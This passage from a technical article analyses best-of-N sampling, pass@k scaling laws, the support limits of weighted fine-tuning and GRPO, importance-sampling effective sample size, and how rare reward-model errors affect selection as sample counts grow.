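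A good coverage profile is enough for best-of-N to work. To see why, suppose a program draws responses from the reference policy and accepts each with probability π_c/(M π_ref), capped at one. The accepted responses follow the comparison policy, except that those with ratios above M are underrepresented. If Cov_M is at most one half, each draw has at least a 1/(2M) chance of acceptance, so 2M log(1/ε) draws include an accepted response with probability at least 1 − ε. Best-of-N returns the highest-reward draw, which is at least as good as any accepted one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, its expected reward therefore falls short of the comparison policy's by at most Cov_M + ε. For M = 100 and ε = 0.01, this guarantee requires 922 samples.

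Chen and colleagues also prove a converse. For any reference policy and comparison policy, there is a 0/1 reward on which best-of-N falls short by at least half of Cov_2N. This reward gives 1 only to responses whose ratio is at least 2N. The comparison policy produces such a response with probability Cov_2N. Each draw from the reference policy produces one with probability at most Cov_2N/(2N), so the probability that N draws include at least one is at most Cov_2N/2.

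The converse concerns the worst possible reward. On an actual task, the reference policy may reach the right answer in ways the comparison policy seldom uses, so best-of-N can succeed despite a poor coverage profile. When only the final answer counts, Chen and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of answers instead of full responses. The resulting profile is never worse than the one for full responses and can be much better.

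#### Why KL divergence is a weaker guide

Pretraining minimises cross-entropy, which differs from the KL divergence between the training data and the model only by a constant. If u is the ratio π_c/π_ref, then KL(π_c ‖ π_ref) is the mean of log u, whereas the coverage profile is the tail probability that log u is at least log N.

The mean does limit the tail. Markov's inequality requires a non-negative quantity, and log u can be negative, so the proof uses log u − 1 + 1/u instead. This is never negative, and it increases for u above 1. Its average under π_c is at most the KL divergence, because the average of 1/u is a sum of reference probabilities and so is at most 1. Markov's inequality then gives, for N above e,

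Cov_N ≤ KL/(log N − 1 + 1/N) ≤ KL/log(N/e).

The logarithm makes this bound weak. If the divergence over whole responses is 2 nats, N must reach e^21, or 1.3 billion, before the bound guarantees that Cov_N is below 0.1. Chen and colleagues show that some pairs of policies come close to the bound, so nobody can improve it much in general. For other pairs, it is far too loose. Suppose one kind of response makes up 0.1 percent of the data and the model gives it zero probability. The KL divergence is then infinite, but if the model matches the rest of the data well, Cov_N is only 0.001.

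In a graph-reasoning experiment by Chen and colleagues, the two measures moved in opposite directions. The researchers trained a small GPT-2-style transformer to find a path through a layered graph. Each graph had eight intermediate layers, two of which offered a choice between an odd-numbered and an even-numbered node, so there were four valid paths. The training data used only one of them for each graph. In 90 percent of the graphs, the correct node was odd in odd-numbered layers and even in even-numbered ones. In the other 10 percent, the rule was reversed. The prompt contained a feature that distinguished the two kinds of graph, but it was too hard for this model to learn during fine-tuning.

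KL divergence improved throughout fine-tuning. Cov_N improved until partway through, when the model handled both kinds of graph about equally well. It then got worse as the model fitted the common kind at the expense of the rare one. Across checkpoints, KL divergence and Cov_N predicted pass@N about equally well at small N, but Cov_N predicted it better at large N.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the model can't tell the graphs apart and gives each rule probability 0.5. Its KL divergence from the data is 0.69 nats. Changing the probabilities to 0.9 for the common rule and 0.1 for the rare one lowers the divergence to 0.33 and raises pass@1 from 50 to 82 percent. But pass@5 falls from 96.9 to 94.1 percent, because five samples now often miss the rare rule. Cov_5 rises from 0 to 0.1.

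The task shows that the checkpoint with the lowest loss can be the wrong one to sample from. The researchers designed it to create this conflict, though, so it does not show how often the conflict occurs when large models are pretrained. Checking this on real data is difficult because both measures depend on the true probabilities of the training texts, which nobody knows unless another model generated the texts.

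### From exponential decay to a power law

On a single prompt, the miss probability falls exponentially with N, but averages over benchmarks often fall much more slowly. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 samples per problem from models that are now old, and measured the share of problems solved at least once. They call this share "coverage". It is pass@k averaged over problems, so here a larger value is better. On competitive programming problems, Gemma-2B's coverage rose from 0.02 percent with one sample to 7.1 percent with 10,000. On MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9 percent with 100 samples to 98.4 percent with 10,000. The logarithm of coverage often followed a power law in the number of samples. When misses are rare, that amounts to a miss rate proportional to N^−b for some b. The fit was poor in some cases, most clearly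 on formal proofs.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained how the average miss probability can follow a power law when failure falls exponentially on each prompt. They confirmed the exponential fall in data from mathematics problems and jailbreak attempts. The power law comes from how p varies between prompts. After N draws, almost all prompts with p well above 1/N have a success, and most prompts with p well below 1/N have none, so the average miss probability is roughly the share of prompts with p below 1/N. If that share shrinks as a power of 1/N, the average miss probability does too.

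For the exact result, suppose the density of p across prompts is close to c p^(b−1) when p is small, for some positive c and b. For large N only small values of p matter, and for these (1 − p)^N is close to exp(−Np). The average miss probability is then about

∫ exp(−Np) c p^(b−1) dp.

Substituting z = Np takes a factor of N^−b outside the integral and leaves c ∫ z^(b−1) exp(−z) dz. That integral is the gamma function Γ(b), so the average miss probability is approximately c Γ(b) N^−b. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, that under mild conditions a power law in the average requires a density of this form near zero.

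If p is uniform between 0 and 1, then b = 1 and the average miss probability is exactly 1/(N + 1). A third set, the spread set, also has an average p of 0.1, with p following a Beta distribution with parameters 0.5 and 4.5, which gives b = 0.5. The spread set misses 20 percent of prompts at N = 100, 6.5 percent at 1,000 and 2.1 percent at 10,000. Each tenfold increase in samples cuts the misses by a factor of only about 3.2. The spread set misses fewer prompts than the split set at N = 100, but about 900 times as many at 10,000.

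Response coverage C, the average of 1/p, is useful only when it is finite, which requires the exponent b to be above 1. The misses then fall faster than 1/N. For the uniform and spread sets, C is infinite even though more samples keep reducing the misses.

*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) shows that the slow decline comes from a change in which prompts remain unsolved. Easier prompts tend to be solved first and drop out, while the difficulty of each remaining prompt stays the same. If p starts with a Beta(α, β) distribution, then among prompts that have failed n times it has a Beta(α, β + n) distribution, and the next draw succeeds with probability α/(α + β + n). In the spread set, this probability is 10 percent at the start, 0.48 percent after 100 failures and 0.005 percent after 10,000.

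The misses do not always follow a power law. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) proves that they fall faster than any power of N if the density of p vanishes near zero at least as fast as exp(−c/p^a) for some positive a and c. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a decline this fast for Llama 3 8B, which attackers could jailbreak on every prompt within the sampling budget, so there was no tail of nearly impossible prompts. Any real benchmark is also finite, so once N is well above 1/p for its hardest solvable prompt, the remaining decline is exponential, down to a floor equal to the share of prompts with p = 0.

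Training can change the exponent. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) analyses a linear regression model in which some inputs have much noisier targets than others. As the training set grows, the exponent rises until it reaches a limit that depends only on the distribution of the noise. In this model, training is the better use of compute until the exponent stops rising, and extra attempts are better after that. Levi found similar behaviour in an image-labelling dataset and a small mathematics task, but language models are very different from linear models, so the limit may not apply to them.

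### Forecasting misses at larger N

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, explain why fitting a straight line on logarithmic axes to results from a few samples per prompt often fails to predict the miss rate at a much larger N. The points on the curve all come from the same samples, so their errors are not independent, and the trend at small N may not continue at larger N. For example, if the miss rate is 0.9/N + 0.01/N^0.1, the first term is 11 times the second at N = 10, but the second is 44 times the first at N = 10,000.

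Kazdan and colleagues instead fit a Beta distribution of p directly to the numbers of successes and failures, and draw more samples for prompts with few successes. In tests on mathematics, programming and jailbreak prompts, their forecasts were closer than those of earlier methods to the results from 10,000 samples per prompt.

Such a forecast still relies on the assumed shape of the distribution. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) shows that with n samples per prompt, the success counts determine only the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^n, because the probability of any given number of successes is the average of a polynomial in p of degree n. The miss probability at a larger N also depends on the averages of higher powers. If the prompts are random draws from some population, testing more of them at the same n makes the estimates of the first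 n averages more precise but does not determine the averages of higher powers.

If a share q of prompts is unsolved after n samples, the share unsolved after a larger number N lies between q^(N/n) and q. With 10 percent unsolved at 100 samples, the share unsolved at 1,000 could range from one in ten billion, if all prompts are equally hard, to 10 percent, if the unsolved prompts are impossible.

The full distribution of success counts narrows this range, sometimes by a lot. Singh and Singh reanalysed four sets of results that Brown and colleagues had released, and asked how precisely 16 samples per problem could determine the miss rate at 1,000. Even with sampling noise removed, the highest possible value was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest, with the largest ratio for Llama-3-70B-Instruct on MATH. With 64 samples per problem, the range for MATH shrank to about 3 percent.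 The range for a set of grade-school problems almost disappeared, because nearly every miss came from one problem. The model had solved that problem 13 times in 10,000 attempts, and had a success rate above 20 percent on every other problem. A smooth Beta curve can't represent such an outlier, and its forecast was too low by a factor of at least 85.

Response coverage is even harder to estimate, because the average of 1/p depends most on the prompts with the fewest successes. In the programming results that Singh and Singh examined, 87 of 140 problems had no success in 10,000 samples. If each of those problems has p = 10^-5, C is at least 62,000. If even one has p = 0, C is infinite, and we can't tell from the samples which case is true.

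## Why optimisation cannot recover what was never sampled

In the running example, a batch of 1,000 samples contains no correct response 36.8 percent of the time. The developer can still choose the weights, the value of β, the optimiser and the length of training. A common argument holds that none of these choices can make up for the missing responses. It has four premises:

1. The only data for the prompt are the N stored responses and their rewards.
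2. The training objective gives weight only to those responses, and no weight is negative.
3. The trained policy gives probability only to responses that the objective weights.
4. No other information about the prompt enters the training.

If the batch contains no near-optimal responses, the objective gives those responses no weight. A trained policy confined to the weighted responses therefore never produces a near-optimal one.

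The first three premises are enough for this conclusion. The fourth matters if the policy can also assign probability to responses outside the batch. Suppose one of m unsampled responses is correct, and all are equally plausible. The stored rewards are zero in every case, so training produces the same policy whichever response is correct. That policy's probabilities for the m candidates sum to at most 1, so its average chance of answering correctly is at most 1/m.

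Every way around the argument violates at least one of its premises. Sampling again from the improved model or adding a solution written by a person violates premise 1. Using negative weights violates premise 2. Using a neural network that generalises from the stored responses to similar ones violates premise 3. Rewarding individual steps violates premise 4, as does learning from other prompts, which also requires the network to generalise.

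### The distribution that weighted fine-tuning fits

Weighted fine-tuning minimises the average of −w(x, y) log π(y | x) over responses from some sampler q. Shu and colleagues prove that this is the same as fitting the policy

π̃(y | x) = q(y | x) w(x, y) / w̄(x),

where w̄(x) is the average weight under q. They call π̃ the induced target. To see why, replace q × w in the loss with w̄ × π̃. For one prompt the loss becomes

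w̄(x) [KL(π̃ ‖ π) + H(π̃)].

The entropy H(π̃) doesn't depend on π, so the loss is lowest when π = π̃. The target π̃ depends on the sampler q and the weights only through their product, and no finite weight can make that product positive where q is zero.

In an actual run, N stored responses take the place of q. The weights are exp(r/β)/Ẑ, where Ẑ is the batch average of exp(r/β), and the induced target gives each stored response its weight divided by N. Everything outside the batch gets zero. For the running example with N = 1,000, the target depends on how many correct responses happen to be in the batch:

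| Correct responses in the batch | Chance of this | Ẑ | Target's probability of a correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.8% | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 36.8% | 23.0 | 95.7% |
| 2 | 18.4% | 45.1 | 97.8% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 67.1 | 98.5% |

One correct response among the 1,000 samples is enough to bring the target to the level of the Boltzmann target π*. If all the samples are wrong, the target is spread evenly over 1,000 wrong answers.

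### The support price

The regularised objective equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*), so a policy Q falls short of the optimum by β KL(Q ‖ π*). Shu and colleagues calculate the smallest possible shortfall for a policy that gives probability only to a set S, such as the stored support. It is

β log(1/π*(S)),

where π*(S) is the total probability that the Boltzmann target gives to S. This is the support price.

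The proof is short. Let π*_S be the Boltzmann target restricted to S, with its probabilities divided by π*(S) so that they sum to one. On S, π* equals π*(S) × π*_S, and therefore

KL(Q ‖ π*) = KL(Q ‖ π*_S) + log(1/π*(S)).

The first term on the right is zero when Q = π*_S and positive otherwise, so the best policy confined to S is π*_S, which keeps the Boltzmann target's proportions within S. The second term remains even for this policy. If S contains none of a set A, π*(S) is at most 1 − π*(A), so the second term is at least β log(1/(1 − π*(A))).

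In the running example, π*, the optimum, is correct with probability 0.957 and incorrect with probability 0.0434. A policy that never produces a correct response scores at least 0.1 × log(1/0.0434), or 0.314 reward units, below π*. This gap equals the entire score of π*. The best such policy scores about −0.0001, slightly below the untrained reference policy's 0.001. The score falls by less than the reward, which drops from 0.957 to 0, because the policy also avoids the optimum's penalty of 0.643.

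Multiplying 0.314 by the miss probability gives a lower bound on the average loss over many batches. This bound is 0.259 for 192 samples, 0.115 for 1,000 and 0.016 for 2,995.

The effect on pass@k is more severe. A policy confined to S succeeds on each draw with probability Q(A ∩ S), so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − Q(A ∩ S))^k.

If the batch missed A, a policy confined to that batch has zero chance of producing an output in A, for every number of attempts k. The untrained reference policy would have a 63 percent chance at k = 1,000 and a 99.995 percent chance at k = 10,000. Training the confined policy on such a batch is therefore worse than no training, and the difference grows with k.

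### Why better optimisation does not help

If all 1,000 responses in a batch are incorrect, the induced target is an even spread over those responses. More epochs bring the model closer to that target, and a model that fits it exactly never produces a correct response.

Lowering β does not change that target. Every stored reward is 0 and exp(0/β) is 1 for any β, so the weights stay equal. A lower β does increase the shortfall caused by the miss, because it makes the optimum more valuable. The shortfall rises from 0.31 at β = 0.1 to 0.65 at β = 0.05 and 0.93 at β = 0.01, approaching the full unit of reward.

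When all N samples for a prompt fail, changing their nonnegative weights can only redistribute probability among the failures. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning gives them all zero weight, so the prompt drops out of training, as five of Chaudhry's problems did.

A precise estimate of Z(x) doesn't recover the missing outputs either, and an estimate can look precise when it is wrong. All the rewards in the failed batch are equal, so Ẑ is exactly 1 and its usual standard error is zero, although the true value is 23.0. If the developer knew the true value, each weight would fall from 1 to 0.043, with no change in their ratios. The weights should average 1, so an average of 0.043 would indicate that the batch represents only about 4 percent of the Boltzmann target, but the developer would still have no samples from the other 96 percent.

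### Long responses and lost variety

The figure of 0.314 is a lower bound. The exact value depends on how much of the target the stored texts cover. For long responses, they cover almost none of it, even when some of them are correct.

The model that Wu and colleagues measured gives a typical response a probability of roughly exp(−4,600). Suppose all 1,000 stored responses in the running example have this probability. The exact loss from confining the policy to these responses is 459.6 reward units if none is correct and 459.3 if one is. Finding a correct response still reduces the loss by 0.31, but nearly all of it comes from confining the policy to 1,000 fixed texts, regardless of whether any is correct.

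In practice, even the reduction of 0.31 would be hard to detect. It corresponds to about 3 nats, and the log-probabilities of real responses of this length vary by far more. The exact value is therefore a poor measure of whether a batch contains what training needs. A larger batch wouldn't change this, because the number of token sequences expressing one idea grows exponentially with their length, as *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) argues.

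The theorem, however, holds for any set S, not just a list of texts. Suppose S contains every possible response whose final answer appeared in the batch, so that the model can reword the stored solutions freely but can't reach a new answer. If the batch contains a correct response, S holds at least 95.7 percent of the target, and the shortfall from restricting the model to S is at most 0.0044. Otherwise, the shortfall is at least 0.314. The shortfall now depends on whether the batch contains a correct response, but only because we assumed that the model generalises to new wordings and not to new answers. The theorem gives no reason to expect a network to have that limit.

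Reinforcement learning can also make a model's wording more varied while making its answers less varied. Wu and colleagues found that two models trained this way, ProRL and DAPO-32B, had higher uncertainty per token but more concentrated final answers. Varied wording after training is therefore weak evidence that a model has kept its variety of answers.

### Best-of-N and all-failure batches

The argument holds for best-of-N even without premise 3, because best-of-N always outputs one of the stored responses. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves a related result for selection algorithms in general. When N is too small given the reference policy's coverage, there are problems on which every such algorithm falls short of a good comparison policy.

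Policy-gradient methods respond to a miss differently. The basic one, REINFORCE, changes the model's parameters in the direction

r(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x),

averaged over the sampled responses. The gradient of log π(y | x), called the score, is the direction that makes y more likely. With a 0/1 reward, as Huang and colleagues point out, the estimated gradient is zero unless the batch contains a correct response. The model then stays as it was, so p is still 0.001 and the next batch has the same chance of a hit. Weighted fine-tuning on equal weights would instead have trained the model to imitate the failures.

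GRPO also makes no adjustment when a group's rewards are all equal, and its formula shows why. Each response has an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided in the standard form by the group's standard deviation. Suppose k of the G responses in a group are correct. The standard deviation is σ = √(k(G − k))/G, a correct response has an advantage of (1 − k/G)/σ, and an incorrect one has −(k/G)/σ. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that multiplying advantages by scores and averaging over the group gives

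σ × (average score of correct responses − average score of incorrect responses).

The coefficient σ is zero when the responses in a group are all wrong or all right. In a group of eight, one correct response gives a σ of 0.33, about two thirds of the maximum of 0.5, which is reached at an even split.

When all the responses in a group are safe, or all are unsafe, the group gives GRPO no reward signal. If the objective includes a KL penalty, that penalty still acts on the group, but it contains no information about reward. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) gives this lack of signal as the reason GRPO learned nothing from 30 prompts but began to learn with 1,000. Each of the 30 prompts came up about 80 times in training, and those whose groups had become unanimous no longer contributed a reward signal. The paper doesn't report how many groups were unanimous,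 so this explanation remains untested.

#### Learning from failures alone

An algorithm can get a training signal from a group in which every response fails by giving failures a negative weight. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, trained Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with four responses per group. In one run with group-relative advantages, all four responses were wrong in 54.75 percent of 800 groups and right in 14.5 percent. They compared group-relative advantages with a fixed advantage of 2r − 1, which is +1 for correct responses and −1 for incorrect ones.

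An all-wrong group now pushes the model away from the responses in that group, which Nie and colleagues prove raises p on average. The average score over all responses is always zero, so moving the model away from the average incorrect response also moves it towards the average correct one. The expected contribution of all-wrong groups is (1 − p)^(G−1) ∇p, where ∇p is the direction that increases p fastest.

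Accuracy started at 25.5 percent. After 200 steps, it was 73.8 percent with the fixed advantage and 28.4 percent with the group-relative one. With groups of eight, the scores were 85.8 and 81.7 percent, respectively.

These gains probably did not come from recovering rare solutions. Shu and colleagues measured 92.0 percent on GSM8K for Qwen3.5-9B before they trained it. The much lower starting score in the other experiment suggests a problem with the answer format or the length limit rather than with the mathematics. Nie and colleagues report that the fixed advantage raised pass@1 by 11.9 points but pass@100 by only 2.2, and they conclude that it mainly makes existing solutions easier to find.

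If p is the probability of a correct response, its gradient ∇p equals p times the average score (the gradient of the log-probability) of the correct responses, so it shrinks in proportion to p. In a model that adjusts each response separately, reducing the probability of a failed response would spread the removed probability over all other responses in proportion to their current probabilities. With p near 0.001, the correct responses would receive about a thousandth of it.

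The same rule applies to individual tokens, where most of the probability goes to the remaining token that is already most likely. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) found that training only on incorrect responses slowed the concentration of probability on the top-ranked token but didn't stop it. Negative weights can do much more if the failures share a feature that correct responses lack and the network learns to avoid that feature. Learning to avoid it is generalisation, so this way around premise 2 also depends on premise 3 being false.

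### Deficient support in logged bandit data

Recommender-system researchers faced a version of this problem before it arose for language models. In a contextual bandit, a program sees a context, chooses one action and observes the reward for that action only. Similarly, a language model sees a prompt, produces a response and receives a verifier's score for that response. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) studies how to learn a better policy from the logs of an old one, π₀, when π₀ never chooses some of the actions.

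The standard estimate of a new policy's reward is the average of r × π(y | x)/π₀(y | x) over the logs. It leaves out the new policy's reward from actions that π₀ never takes, and more logs don't reduce this error. Let D be the largest probability, averaged over contexts, that any policy under consideration gives to those actions. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that for some rewards, learning from unlimited logs can return a policy that is worse than the best one by at least D times the range of the reward. They prove this by giving the highest reward to every action that π₀ never takes and the lowest to all the others.

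Truncated sampling can give a high-reward output zero probability, in which case no number of samples will produce it. If the output has nonzero probability, it was missed because the batch was finite, and drawing more samples can find it.

The bandit work also shows why the zero point of the reward matters. The standard estimate in effect counts an unlogged action as having reward 0. This is the worst possible value when rewards run from 0 to 1, so learning avoids unlogged actions, but it is the best possible value when rewards run from −1 to 0. Suppose a policy gives 60 percent of its probability to unlogged actions, each with a true reward of −1, and its true average is −0.7. Its estimated average is −0.1, so the estimate cannot distinguish it from a policy whose true average is −0.1. In the experiments, shifting the rewards from the 0 to 1 range to the −1 to 0 range badly damaged learning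 with the standard estimate.

The 2r − 1 advantage makes a similar shift. It is negative for failures and zero by default for unsampled responses, so probability moves towards unsampled responses whether or not they are good.

Sachdeva and colleagues tested three remedies on an image-labelling task with ten categories and on credit-card data. Forbidding unlogged actions makes premise 3 a rule, and it performed poorly, probably because the best action was often among those forbidden. Predicting the missing rewards from similar logged cases means premise 4 no longer holds. This worked well with a good prediction model, but became less accurate as the researchers removed input features from the model. Allowing unlogged actions but capping their total probability performed well throughout.

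Applying the cap requires an estimate of the total probability that the new policy gives to unlogged actions. This can be computed from the logs, because the average of π/π₀ falls short of 1 by that amount. The average weight of 0.043 would similarly show how much of the Boltzmann target is missing. Two of the remedies gave good results, which shows that learning can succeed beyond the logged support. However, the tasks were favourable because the same ten labels recur across thousands of images, whereas a long response almost never recurs.

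### Confinement as an assumption about neural networks

The loss from missing support applies to policies confined to S, and Shu and colleagues acknowledge that their error bound for unrestricted neural networks doesn't include it. They have to assume a fit restricted to the stored support to add this loss to the other sources of error. Without truncation, a network's nominal support includes every response, so premise 3 is never exactly true, although very long training on one prompt could make it nearly true.

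The paper's own experiments depend on that claim being false. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on eight weighted responses per training problem raised its accuracy on GSM8K test problems from 87.7 to 90.7 percent, although the batch contained no responses to those test problems. The logs don't record which training problems had a correct response, so the experiments can't show what happened on the ones that had none.

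Generalisation doesn't always remove the need for extensive sampling. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) analyses models that share parameters across responses. Each response has a fixed list of features, and training adjusts the log-probabilities by a weighted sum of those features. An algorithm can then infer the rewards of responses it has never sampled. With the right exploration method, the number of rewards it must observe depends on the number of features, not on the reference policy's coverage.

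Foster and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of samples the algorithm must generate. Up to constants, the bound is the smaller of exp(R_max/β), where R_max is the highest possible reward, and the largest value of π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x). In the running example these are 22,026 and 957, so the bound is of the order of 957, close to 1/p. It holds even if the algorithm can sample from any model in the class, including improved ones. This is a worst-case result, so some problems with these values need that many samples and others may need far fewer. In the hard problems, an algorithm can learn from a few rewards what a good response would look like and still need about 1/p samples to produce one.

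## Why one good sample is not enough, and what more samples cost

In the running example, a batch of 2,995 samples has a 95 percent chance of containing at least one correct response, and contains about three on average. Best-of-N with an accurate verifier needs only one, but fine-tuning on a stored batch needs more. The target distribution for fine-tuning, π*, spreads 95.7 percent of its probability over all the correct responses that the reference policy could produce. If a batch of 1,000 contains only one correct response, the weights put all 95.7 percent on that response, and the model learns its method, its wording and any reasoning errors that happened not to spoil the answer.

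Suppose half of the reference policy's correct solutions use induction and half use contradiction. Three correct responses will all use the same method a quarter of the time. Estimating the share of induction to within 10 percentage points, at 95 percent confidence, takes about 96 correct responses. At one correct response per 1,000 samples, that is about 96,000 samples, 32 times as many as it takes to be fairly sure of finding one correct response.

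### Effective sample size

Let w(x, y) = π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) be the weight that makes π* the target of fine-tuning. Its average over reference samples is 1. The average of its square is the second moment,

C₂ = E_ref[w²],

and the effective sample size is N/C₂. If the target equals the reference policy, every weight is 1, C₂ is 1 and all N samples count fully. If a few samples carry most of the weight, C₂ is large. As *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) explains, a weighted estimate is then about as noisy as an unweighted one from only N/C₂ samples.

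With the running example's weights of 957 and 0.043,

C₂ = 0.001 × 957² + 0.999 × 0.043² ≈ 915.

A batch of 3,000 samples therefore has an effective size of about 3.3, close to the three correct responses it contains on average. An effective size of 100 would take 91,500 samples.

No other target that is nearly always correct can avoid this cost. Let s be the target's probability of a correct response, which is the average of w × 1_A over reference samples, where 1_A is 1 for correct responses and 0 for the rest. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

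s² = (E_ref[w × 1_A])² ≤ E_ref[w²] × E_ref[1_A] = C₂ p.

Shu and colleagues prove that if the target succeeds with probability at least 1 − η, then C₂ ≥ (1 − η)²/p. The effective sample size is therefore at most Np/(1 − η)², which for small η is barely more than Np, the expected number of correct responses.

Shu and colleagues combine the two needs in one theorem. To see the near-optimal set with probability 1 − δ, and also estimate an average under the target to within ε, the batch size must be of the order of

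max{log(1/δ)/p, L² C₂ log(1/δ)/ε²},

where L is the range of the quantity being averaged. With L = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the first term is about 3,000 and the second about 274,000. These terms leave out constants, and the full inequality behind the second one guarantees this accuracy only at about 720,000 samples. The theorem's name calls this a barrier, but only the first term is a strict requirement. The second comes from an upper bound on the error, so it shows how many samples are enough for any bounded quantity, and some quantities need fewer. The share of induction needed 96,000.

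### What a different β can and cannot change

The developer can reduce the variance by raising β, which makes the weights more even. For 3,000 samples at p = 0.001:

| β | Target's chance of a correct response | C₂ | Effective sample size | Miss probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 1.003 | 2,991 | 5.0% |
| 0.2 | 13% | 17.5 | 172 | 5.0% |
| 0.15 | 44% | 194 | 15 | 5.0% |
| 0.1 | 95.7% | 915 | 3.3 | 5.0% |
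| 0.05 | 99.9998% | 1,000 | 3.0 | 5.0% |

The last column is constant because β does not affect how the samples are drawn. A high β gives a precise estimate of a target that is seldom correct. When β is below about 0.1, C₂ is close to its limit of 1/p, so sharpening the target further adds little variance.

Some reinforcement learning methods make this trade automatically. *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (2026) describes a method for training on responses from an out-of-date version of the model. The method replaces each weight w with w^α, using the largest α up to 1 that keeps each group's effective sample size above a set share of the group. Doing the same to the weights exp(r/β) gives exp(αr/β), which is equivalent to raising β to β/α. Getting an effective sample size of 100 from 3,000 samples would require an α of about 0.53, or a β of 0.19. The new target would be correct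 17 percent of the time and would score 0.099 on the original objective, with β at 0.1, compared with 0.314 for π*.

Capping the largest weights, another common remedy, has the same effect as raising β when the reward is 0 or 1, because there are then only two different weights and a cap can only change the ratio between them.

### The exp(KL) sample size

C₂ is sometimes too pessimistic. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, show that under a condition that often holds, the number of samples needed is about exp(D), where D = KL(target ‖ reference). Let Y be a response drawn from the target. With exp(D + t) samples, for t ≥ 0, the average error in estimating the mean of a function f is at most

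‖f‖ × [e^(−t/4) + 2√P(log w(Y) > D + t/2)],

where ‖f‖ is the root mean square of f under the target. With only exp(D − t) samples, the average weight, which should be close to 1, reaches 1 − δ with probability at most

e^(−t/2) + P(log w(Y) ≤ D − t/2)/(1 − δ).

The condition is that log w(Y) stays close to its average, D, which makes both of the probabilities in these formulas small.

The condition holds perfectly when the target is the reference policy conditioned on success. Every correct response then has a weight of 1/p and every other response has a weight of 0. So log w(Y) always equals log(1/p), D equals log(1/p), and

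exp(D) = 1/p.

C₂ is also 1/p for this target, so the general theorem gives the same sample-size scale as the miss probability. Both reflect how often a batch contains no correct response, which makes its weights sum to zero. With 100 samples in the running example, a tenth of 1/p, this happens in 90.5 percent of batches.

For other targets, exp(D) is never larger than C₂ but can be much smaller. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this inequality to show that the effective sample size is at most N/exp(D). If the reference is 100 flips of a fair coin and the target is 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time, the estimated number of samples is 2.8 million using C₂ and about 3,700 using exp(D), though the second estimate is reliable only to within a factor of about 50.

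In the running example at β = 0.15, exp(D) is about 11 and C₂ is 194. Here exp(D) is misleading, because 11 samples include a correct response only about 1 percent of the time, yet correct responses make up 44 percent of the target. The condition that log w be close to its average fails, since log w is either 6.1 or −0.6 and its average is 2.4. The coin's weight is a product of 100 small factors, and the ratio between two models' probabilities for a long response is also a product of many small factors. A weight that depends on a single pass or fail behaves more like a lottery prize, and C₂ is the better guide for weights of this kind.

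Neither figure is easy to estimate from the batch itself. The usual estimate of effective sample size is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For 3,000 incorrect responses, whose weights are all equal, this is 3,000. Replacing one of them with a correct response lowers it to 1.3. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that a similar check, based on the estimated variance, can pass when the batch is still far too small. They suggest instead averaging the largest weight's share of the total over many batches, and accepting a batch size if the average is below, say, 0.01. They also give a counterexample to this check, in which one rare outcome has about half of the target's probability. A rare correct response causes much the same problem. With p = 10^-6 and β = 0.05, the average share for batches of 1,000 is about 0.002, which passes the check, although 999 in 1,000 such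 batches contain no correct response.

### Rare errors in the reward

With an accurate verifier, the only downside of drawing more samples is the extra computation. But a learned reward model sometimes gives a high score to a bad response. If the reference model produces such responses with probability q, at least one appears among N samples with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N. Increasing N therefore makes these rare errors more likely to appear, just as it does rare successes.

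Suppose q is 0.0001 in the running example, a tenth of p. If these errors score above every correct response, best-of-N succeeds only when the batch has a correct response and no such error, which has probability (1 − q)^N − (1 − p − q)^N. If they merely tie with correct responses and the system picks at random among the top scorers, the outcome is quite different:

| N | At least one correct | At least one error | Success if errors score higher | Success if errors tie |
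|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 9.4% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 9.5% | 57.2% | 60.7% |
| 2,400 | 90.9% | 21.3% | 71.5% | 84.4% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 63.2% | 36.8% | 90.9% |
| 30,000 | practically 100% | 95.0% | 5.0% | 90.9% |

In the first case, success peaks near N = log(1 + p/q)/p, or 2,400, and then falls towards zero. A developer who knows neither p nor q can't locate the peak, which differs from prompt to prompt.

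In the second case, success levels off at p/(p + q). *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives the exact success rate when a verifier accepts or rejects each response. The rate is (a/b)(1 − (1 − b)^N), where a is the chance that a sample is both correct and accepted, and b is the chance that it is accepted at all. This rate never falls as N grows, but it can't exceed a/b, the verifier's precision. That ceiling can be very low when successes are rare. If the verifier accepts every correct response and 1 percent of incorrect ones, the ceiling in the running example is 9.1 percent.

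More verification can lower the ceiling. Iyengar proves that taking a majority vote over several judgements does so whenever the vote multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. This can happen when judges make the same mistakes. On a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges.

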